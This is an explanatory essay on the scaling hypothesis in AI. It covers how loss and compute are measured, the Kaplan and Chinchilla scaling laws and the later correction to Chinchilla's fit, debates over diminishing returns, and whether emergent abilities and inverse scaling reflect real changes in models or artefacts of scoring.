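# The scaling hypothesis: is compute the main driver of AI progress, and could the idea be kept secret?

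## What does the scaling hypothesis claim?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple, general learning methods produce ever more capable artificial intelligence when given larger models, more data and more computation. Around 2019, staff at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, believed this so firmly that they said the secret of their work was one word, "scale", and would fit on a grain of rice. Few researchers elsewhere agreed at the time. The idea has since become the foundation of the AI industry, but people often use it to mean different things, some much better supported than others.

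### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer. The weights, also called parameters, start out random. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into them, so what the network can do depends on the values that training gives them.

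Language models are neural networks that process and predict text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds the model passages from a very large body of text and code. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

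The loss is the model's average error at this task. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, its error there is −log p, and the loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ, given all the tokens before it).

The loss is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss on a token is one bit if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, and eight bits if it gave a probability of 1/256. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero on real text because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

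Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that brought the scaling hypothesis into public debate in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That equals 10¹⁵ operations per second for 3,640 days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. This was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the board game Go a few years earlier. GPT-3's compute cost a few million dollars.

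Model size, data and compute usually grow together. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay on training large models, helps explain why by comparing the model to a telescope pointed at its training data. The number of parameters is the width of the aperture, and the amount of data is the exposure time. A wider aperture and a longer exposure both resolve finer detail, but they draw on the same compute budget.

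### Four claims under one name

The hypothesis breaks up into four claims that can be true or false separately.

1. Loss falls predictably with scale. A developer who has trained several small models can forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying for it.
2. Lower loss brings new abilities. A model that predicts text better also becomes able to do things, such as translation or arithmetic, that smaller models could not do.
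3. Scale matters more than new ideas. Over any long period, extra compute and data explain more of the progress than clever methods do.
4. Scale alone reaches human-level AI. No further breakthrough is necessary, only more of the same.

The claim about predictable loss is the narrowest. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* finds clear laws only for how a model's loss on text from one fixed source depends on its number of parameters and the amount of data from that source. But the industry has used "scaling" to mean larger models, then better data, and more recently reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning, so the fitted curves have lent credibility to things they do not measure.

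Even if the scaling curves hold, the claim about new abilities could fail, because loss could keep falling through better predictions of things nobody cares about. Scaling could also produce more progress than new ideas for a decade, then level off below human ability. Or scaling alone could be enough to reach human ability in principle, but better methods could get there first at a fraction of the cost.

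No theory guarantees any of the four. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that nobody yet knew why scaling works and that it was "almost entirely an empirical fact". He told Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that we can only infer by induction that the next two years will resemble the last ten.

### The idea before GPT-3

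Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to a form of the idea through frustration with slow computers. In the early 1970s he was trying to get a computer to see in stereo and found the hardware far too weak. His advisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, about "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" of them, as Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Moravec set out to calculate how much computing power a mind needs.

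Moravec's best-known estimate, from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers had already reproduced in software. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) in total. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec extrapolated the historical fall in computing costs and concluded that cheap machines of that power would arrive in the 2020s. He also attributed AI's poor record to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but research groups had to use ever cheaper machines, so the power available to an AI program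 stayed near 1 MIPS.

Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power were uncertain, and rose a hundredfold between 1974 and the 1990s. They also concern the power needed to run a mind rather than train one. He anticipated this distinction, expecting that large computers "at the factory" would work through the training data and that manufacturers would then copy the result into many weaker machines.

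Amodei's version came out of OpenAI. In an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" he argued that clever techniques matter very little and that a handful of ingredients matter a great deal. He dates it to 2017, though he also remembers that GPT-1, a model of 2018, had just come out. In February 2026 he listed the ingredients from memory in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*:

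- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, which must cover a broad range
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal that earns a reward
- two further items to do with normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network from blowing up or dying away.

Chips supply the raw compute and the long training, but not the other ingredients, such as broad training data. Amodei's example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it, and its improvement on that text carried over poorly to other kinds. Improvement began to carry over only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide sample of the internet.

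*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives a list of conditions close to Amodei's but draws a different lesson from it. The five conditions are a suitable objective, data with almost endless but learnable structure, an architecture (the network's layout) that stays numerically stable as it grows, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) that does not break down, and the engineering to run it all on many machines. If any one of them is missing, a bigger model may be no better. The essay gives this as the reason the field did not discover scaling immediately, even though anybody could have tried a bigger model. Older optimizers broke down, and scaling became practical only with Adam and its successors.

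Part of the disagreement over scale and ideas is about how to classify advances, so people can disagree while accepting the same historical facts. Amodei treats numerical stability as a practical requirement for using more compute. Someone who counts Adam or the transformer, the architecture behind the GPT models, as an idea will answer that ideas made scaling possible.

The most quoted statement of the case is an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries things and learns from a score). *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a cruder method that uses more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who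 had tried to encode human strategy. Twenty years later, search combined with self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-made edge detectors. Sutton attributes the pattern ultimately to the falling price of computation, which makes plans based on a fixed amount of it outdated within a few years.

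Sutton makes a strong argument for scale over built-in knowledge, but it gives less support to the claim that scale alone reaches human-level AI. His examples are winners picked in hindsight, and each was a method that someone had to find. He names search and learning as the two methods that scale, and says the task is to build in the "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, but he doesn't say that researchers already have all of these.

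### Strong and weak versions

By 2020 Gwern could point to GPT-3 as a test. He had expected the gains from scaling to tail off before models reached 100 billion parameters, and they had not. GPT-3 could also carry on with a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, though nobody had designed it to do so. Gwern called his conclusion the strong scaling hypothesis. Once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. A powerful network is then a weak one scaled up, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. This hypothesis includes all four claims, provided somebody has found such an architecture. Gwern thought that the transformer would do, and that older designs probably would have worked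 too, but less efficiently.

Gwern's example of the weak version was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He wrote that DeepMind in 2020 expected to rebuild something like a mammalian brain module by module. The modules would be very large by the standards of the day and would improve with scale, but researchers would have to invent them one at a time, and compute would mainly help them find the right algorithms. On this view, scale is very important but not sufficient. Gwern was an outsider inferring this from DeepMind's publications and conduct, and he said he was unsure whether Shane Legg, one of its founders, agreed.

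The two versions lead to different budgets. A laboratory that believes the weak version spreads its money over many projects and scales up whichever ones work. OpenAI, which had less money than DeepMind, instead bet on a few simple methods and a lot of compute.

### Does predicting text require understanding?

Gwern argues that learning to predict the next word teaches a model other things too, because people's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, how objects behave and what other people want. A model must capture these things to predict the text well. He describes how this learning progresses, using rough figures from his experience with small models that predict one character at a time.

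| What the model has picked up | Loss, in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it guesses evenly among 256 values) | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Spelling, punctuation, plurals | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to make sense | about 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| Human performance, for comparison | about 0.7 |

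As a language model gets better at predicting text, the early gains are large and easy, and the later ones are tiny and harder to get. Always matching "Janelle" with the right pronoun, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", improves prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track over ten sentences of whether a character is alive or dead improves it even less. Gwern concluded that the last bits are the most valuable, because only reasoning and knowledge of the world can produce them. He also concluded that if a model predicted every passage as well as a person could, it would be hard to deny that it understands.

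He argues that with enough data, a model will learn general methods instead of just memorizing. Early in training, a small table of sums is simpler to store than a general method of addition, so the model memorizes. But no table can hold all the arithmetic on the internet, so as the data grows, the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict.

Gwern did not find this argument convincing before GPT-3. Many algorithms are intelligent in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Even if a sufficiently low loss implied intelligence, he thought, real training runs might never reach it. The necessary text might not exist, the models might be far too small, their architecture might be incapable of abstraction, or they might go on absorbing surface facts forever. GPT-3's success changed his mind. That success is good evidence about GPT-3, but the argument still depends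 on the loss getting low enough, and only experiments can show whether it will.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* raises a further difficulty about what the remaining bits contain. Mathematics is hard for people, but a good model can often predict a mathematics textbook more easily than a stranger's blog, with its odd phrasing and the names of the writer's friends. A model trained on random web pages will therefore learn forum styles and celebrity gossip long before any serious mathematics, even as its loss keeps falling. Better prediction of the internet should still help a little with new mathematical problems, but less and less for each unit of compute. Developers avoid this problem by choosing data closer to the abilities they want, which the essay considers a large part of why tiny models now outperform the giant models of a few years ago. If so, falling loss on general text is less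 closely tied to rising ability than Gwern's table suggests, and some apparent progress from scale comes from better data.

Sutton has a more basic objection to language models, even though people cite his essay in support of them. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He said they have no goal beyond the text and are not corrected by what happens to them afterwards. Patel replied that next-token prediction is itself a guess followed by a correction. Sutton answered that the token is the model's own next action and gives it no information about how the world will respond. Gwern's argument can still hold if writing contains enough information for a model to reconstruct how the world works. Sutton also treated mathematics as a special case, because a machine can work out consequences there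 without observing them.

Sutton would not say outright whether language models are an instance of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, in line with the lesson, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and they may run out of internet text to train on. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happened, language models would be one more example of the approach he warned against in his essay.

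## What do scaling laws measure?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute used in training. Researchers can measure loss quite precisely. The measurements fall on smooth curves, and researchers fit the formula to these curves. People can argue about whether predicting text amounts to understanding it.

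### How a scaling law is made

A research team trains a series of small models that differ in one respect, such as the number of parameters. It records each model's loss on text held back from training, then plots the losses against that quantity on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies a value by ten. The points usually lie close to a straight line. The team extends the line to predict the loss of a larger model that nobody has trained.

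A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the resource that the team varies: parameters, data or compute. L∞ is the floor, the loss that remains because people's writing is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve above the floor, and the exponent α sets how fast the curve falls. Halving the distance to the floor takes four times the resource if α is 0.5, and about a million times if α is 0.05. Language models tend to have small exponents. The slope can also differ between ranges of sizes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, not a theorem.

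### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, mapped such curves at the Chinese company Baidu more than two years before OpenAI published its own. They split each training set into random pieces, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model size for each piece. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training). The exponents below are theirs, and the last column is calculated from them.

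| Task | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification (best guess) | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| German–English translation | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

The measured exponents were smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that existing theory had predicted, so real tasks, especially language, needed far more data than theorists expected. With very little data, the models did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected that with enough data the error would stop falling, though they had not reached that point on any real task.

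Better methods moved the curves down without making them steeper. Two quite different network designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. Switching to the optimizer Adam lowered the loss of the character models by about 5% and left the slope nearly unchanged. A laboratory could therefore compare designs on small datasets and expect the better one to keep its lead. Because the curve is so flat, a team would otherwise need about 1.7 times the data to get a 5% improvement.

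### OpenAI's laws and GPT-3

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers at OpenAI, with guidance from Amodei. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They fitted three laws:

- L = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is 8.8 × 10¹³
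- L = (D₀/D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the dataset and D₀ is 5.4 × 10¹³
- L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days and C₀ is 3.1 × 10⁸.

Each law holds only while the other two resources are plentiful. The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, and have no deeper meaning. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which had 48 narrower layers. The formulas include no minimum loss because Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening, though they accepted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

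The laws also gave advice on how to spend a budget. Training costs about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Total compute is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

and a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase should go into the model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow about 5.5 times and the data only about 1.8 times.

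OpenAI built GPT-3 along these lines, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Multiplying 6 by both numbers gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which agrees with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that Gwern reported. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, compares eight models from 125 million parameters up to the full size. The loss kept to the power law over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. The fitted curve is

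L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

with C in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, 3,640^(−0.048) is about 0.675, so the loss is about 1.73. With ten times the compute it would be about 1.55, or 10% lower. To halve it, a developer would need 2^(1/0.048) times the compute, which is nearly two million. Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 gives one million instead, so a tiny uncertainty in the slope becomes a large one over a long extrapolation.

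### Bits, nats and tokens

The loss of 1.73 is in nats because the loss formula uses the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. GPT-3's perplexity on this curve is about 5.7.

GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, not half as *The Scaling Hypothesis* reports. The essay compares a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 with 1.73 for GPT-3, but the 3.3 appears to be in bits, because Gwern derived it by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10. The natural logarithm, which matches the units of GPT-3's figure, is 2.30, and Kaplan's law gives the same value for a model of GPT-2's size. If anything, the correction strengthens Gwern's case. He asked what a further fall of about 30% might bring if a 50% fall had brought GPT-3's new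 abilities, and a 25% fall had been enough to bring them.

Losses per token and per character are also easy to confuse. A token in OpenAI's web text averages about four characters, so GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats (2.5 bits) per token is roughly 0.6 bits per character. That would be slightly better than the 0.7 that Gwern gives for people, but it is hard to draw any conclusion about human parity from these numbers. The texts differ, and Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments, in which people guessed upcoming letters, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

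The problem has persisted since GPT-3. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses and proposed that the industry use loss as a common measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this but objected that scores depend on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the test data, which vary between developers. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it was unclear whether its figures corrected for that.

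### Why Chinchilla reversed the advice on model size

For two years developers followed Kaplan's advice and made models larger while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this wasted compute. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best use of a budget in three ways:

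- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The losses formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

All three led to nearly the same conclusion, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With four times the compute, the model should be twice as large and trained on twice as much text.

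Kaplan and colleagues overestimated how steeply the best model size rises with compute, largely because of how they measured short training runs. Training usually makes large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and used losses from partway through as estimates for shorter runs. But a run planned to be short would have finished its small adjustments by then and reached a lower loss. Short training therefore looked worse than it was, which distorted the estimates at small compute budgets. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way.

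Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training tokens, and it did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It also needed much less compute to run. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. By that rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

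This is good evidence that the new advice was better than the old advice, but it comes from only two large runs. Chinchilla also used a slightly better optimizer and a different tokenizer, so not all of the gain came from the change in proportions.

### The error in Chinchilla's formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal model of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

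Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to reproduce that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They had no access to the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a graph in DeepMind's paper. The published constants fitted these points badly and implied an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The published margin of error was so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to achieve, but DeepMind had done fewer than 500.

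One cause was rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The other was a mistake in the fitting program, which averaged errors where it should have summed them and so stopped before finding the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

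and it gives an ideal ratio of about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. The advice survived, and the error lay in the one method that disagreed with it.

Putting the two DeepMind models into the corrected formula shows where Chinchilla's advantage came from.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Loss from limited training text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
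| Predicted loss, in nats | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss slightly, but its additional training text lowered the loss by more, for a net difference of only about 1%. The correction to the formula also raised the loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82, a far larger change than the gap between the models. Fits like this are much better for choosing how to spend a budget than for estimating how much improvement remains. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is below the new floor, but this doesn't mean GPT-3 outperformed an ideal model, because the two numbers come from different text and different tokenizers.

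### The limit set by the supply of text

In 2020, the supply of text did not seem to be an obstacle to scaling. Gwern called GPT-3's training data tiny and noted that it would fit on a laptop. Under Kaplan's scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute called for only about 3.5 times as much text, compared with ten times as much under Chinchilla's.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should have about 21 trillion training tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters about 216 trillion. The full dataset OpenAI collected for GPT-3, including a filtered crawl of the web, had about 500 billion tokens. If a developer runs out of new text, making the model larger still helps, but by less and less. Under the corrected formula, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens cannot get its loss below about 1.89, however large it is.

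Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. OpenAI did this with GPT-3's smaller sources, including more than three passes through Wikipedia. But all of DeepMind's runs stopped before finishing one pass through the data, so its law doesn't measure the effect of repeating text. Data quality also matters, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by other researchers in which better text lowered the ideal number of tokens per parameter.

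### How firm the fits are now

The advice to grow models and data together has held up better than the details of the curves. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. It also found that many papers omit details needed to check their results. According to the survey, no known procedure guarantees a good fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on systematic biases in DeepMind's valley method.

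The formula may also need changing. Chinchilla's adds the loss from limited model size to the loss from limited training text, while Kaplan's has the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's interaction with Chinchilla's exponents. On one large set of training runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of Chinchilla's, though the two formulas did about equally well on the most distant extrapolations.

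Theorists have made some progress on why the curves are so regular. One popular suggestion, described in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), is that the power laws are already in the data. A few words are very common and a great many are rare, and if the skills a model needs follow a similar pattern, its loss should fall as a power law too. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. From these two measurements alone they predicted the exponent for data, and it closely matched models they trained from scratch on two collections of text. They describe theirs as the first theory to do this for modern language models. If it holds for the much larger and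 messier datasets that developers use, Amodei's remark that scaling is "almost entirely an empirical fact" will need some revision. It would also help explain why Baidu's different designs, which learned from the same text, shared a slope.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further by proposing fixed exponents for all such models. The part of the loss that training can remove should fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, and other parts in inverse proportion to the network's width and depth. Published data from Chinchilla and from Pythia, another family of language models, are consistent with these exponents. If the exponents are fixed, better methods would change only the coefficients.

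*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Even a perfectly fitted rule would not suit every developer, because developers often have other aims. For example, a developer who expects millions of users may train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### Are the returns poor?

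The philosopher Toby Ord sees the same curves as bad news. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that logarithmic axes make very slow progress look steady. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. On Kaplan's figures, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that fast. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times the compute. He said another halving would take another million-fold increase, and the one after that would probably be "game over".

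Ord's arithmetic is right, but it measures loss from zero. Under Chinchilla's formula, no amount of compute could halve the total loss, because most of it is a floor that training cannot reduce. With compute split in the best way, halving the part above the floor would take about 50 times the compute under the corrected constants, or about 90 times under the original ones. Both are large increases, but far smaller than a millionfold. Which measure is fairer depends on how closely a model's value tracks its distance from the floor, and that can't be determined from the fit.

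The more common reply is that small reductions in loss can be very valuable, and Ord accepts much of this. Compute was so cheap in 2020 that developers could use thousands of times more before it became unaffordable, and a system that could do a large share of human work would justify enormous costs. Financial returns might also rise much faster than accuracy. Gwern considers the last bits of prediction the most valuable and compares them to the rare hard decisions in a person's life, where one bad choice among millions can lead to prison.

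On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the loss of DeepMind's Chinchilla model was only about 4% lower than that of the company's Gopher model, yet Chinchilla got about a fifth fewer MMLU questions wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla may have seen some of the Wikipedia test text in training, so the true fall in loss may have been smaller.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that predicting performance on particular tasks from pretraining loss has proved more difficult than predicting the loss itself. When OpenAI released its loss figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

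## Do new abilities appear as models grow?

A smooth fall in loss matters little unless models also gain new abilities. GPT-3 gave the first strong evidence that they do. Its loss followed the expected curve, but its results on some tasks jumped.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers who wanted a language model to translate or answer trivia usually fine-tuned it, meaning they adjusted its parameters on solved examples of the task. OpenAI instead left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and put the solved examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. OpenAI called this few-shot learning. Scores usually rose with the number of examples, and larger models gained more from them.

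Arithmetic gave the most striking result. The full 175-billion-parameter model answered two-digit additions almost perfectly and three-digit ones correctly about 80% of the time. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time, and the smaller ones mostly failed. Nothing in the loss curve indicated the size at which models would start to do arithmetic.

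OpenAI's paper left open whether the model was learning from the examples or only recognising a task it had met in training. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021), a blogger better known as nostalgebraist, suspected it was only recognising the task. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller. A scientist can find out what a mouse can do by putting food at the end of a maze, but a prompt offers no such incentive, because a language model's training rewards it only for continuing text plausibly, including text by people who make mistakes. A larger model's better score therefore combines improvement at doing the task with improvement at guessing which task the prompt's author has in mind.

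Another blogger, janus, had tested this on translation from French. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often gave a blank line or repeated the French instead of attempting a translation. A clear instruction worked as well as a string of examples, so GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples had mostly served to show which task was wanted.

This weakens much of the evidence from GPT-3, but it doesn't explain the arithmetic. A model that gets half of its two-digit sums right has evidently understood the question. nost accepted that arithmetic was the one case he knew of where scaling seemed to "flip a switch".

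### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found many more such cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On the MMLU exam questions, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above it.

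The size at which an ability appeared varied between model families. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. Some thresholds may also have resulted from how the models were tested. nost had already singled out OpenAI's prompt for the word-meaning task as very poor, and Wei and colleagues warned that all-or-nothing scoring could make steady progress look sudden.

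### Is the jump in the model or in the score?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed that warning into a full argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a task takes ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets the whole task right with probability p¹⁰. The figures here are invented, and each model is ten times as large as the one before.

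| Parameters | Accuracy on one step | Accuracy on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 billion | 70% | 2.8% |
| 100 billion | 80% | 10.7% |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 34.9% |
| 10 trillion | 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy on one step rises by about ten points with each increase in model size, but accuracy on the whole task stays near zero for three sizes and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the contrast. On 100 questions, the model with 1 billion parameters would score exactly zero more than half the time, and a researcher might conclude that it had no ability to do the task.

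The same arithmetic connects loss to ability. If L is a model's average loss, in nats, on the n tokens of a particular answer, the chance that it produces exactly that answer is

e^(−n × L).

For a 100-token answer, cutting the per-token loss from 0.10 to 0.05 raises a model's chance of producing it exactly from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 150. Small, steady improvements in prediction can therefore lead to large changes in which tasks a model can complete.

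Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument in three ways. First, they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit for answers with most digits right, and the jumps became gradual slopes. Testing on many more questions also showed that even the small models did better than chance. Second, in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks from many researchers, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Third, they made ordinary image-recognition networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing a strict enough metric.

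This is strong evidence that many of the reported jumps were partly products of the scoring. Two replies limit what follows from it.

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied that people often want exactly correct answers. To someone who asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is close but useless. The ten-step jump in the table is real for anyone who needs all ten steps, even though the underlying improvement is smooth.

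In the other reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a given task, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even under metrics that gave partial credit.

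People planning ahead mainly need to know whether new abilities can be forecast. A forecaster with good measurements of single-step accuracy who knows how many steps a task takes can often predict roughly when models will manage it. But researchers have usually found the smooth measure only after the jump in ability. Smooth curves are also of little help in forecasting performance on tasks that nobody has thought to measure.

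### Tasks that got worse with size

If lower loss always brought better abilities, larger models should do at least as well as smaller ones on every task. In 2022 a group of researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submitted tasks won prizes. All 11 were third prizes, because no task met the standard for a higher one.

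In one winning task, the prompt asked for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had learned the proverb better. In another, the prompt redefined a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to use the usual value. In both tasks, larger models were better at predicting typical text, which was the wrong answer.

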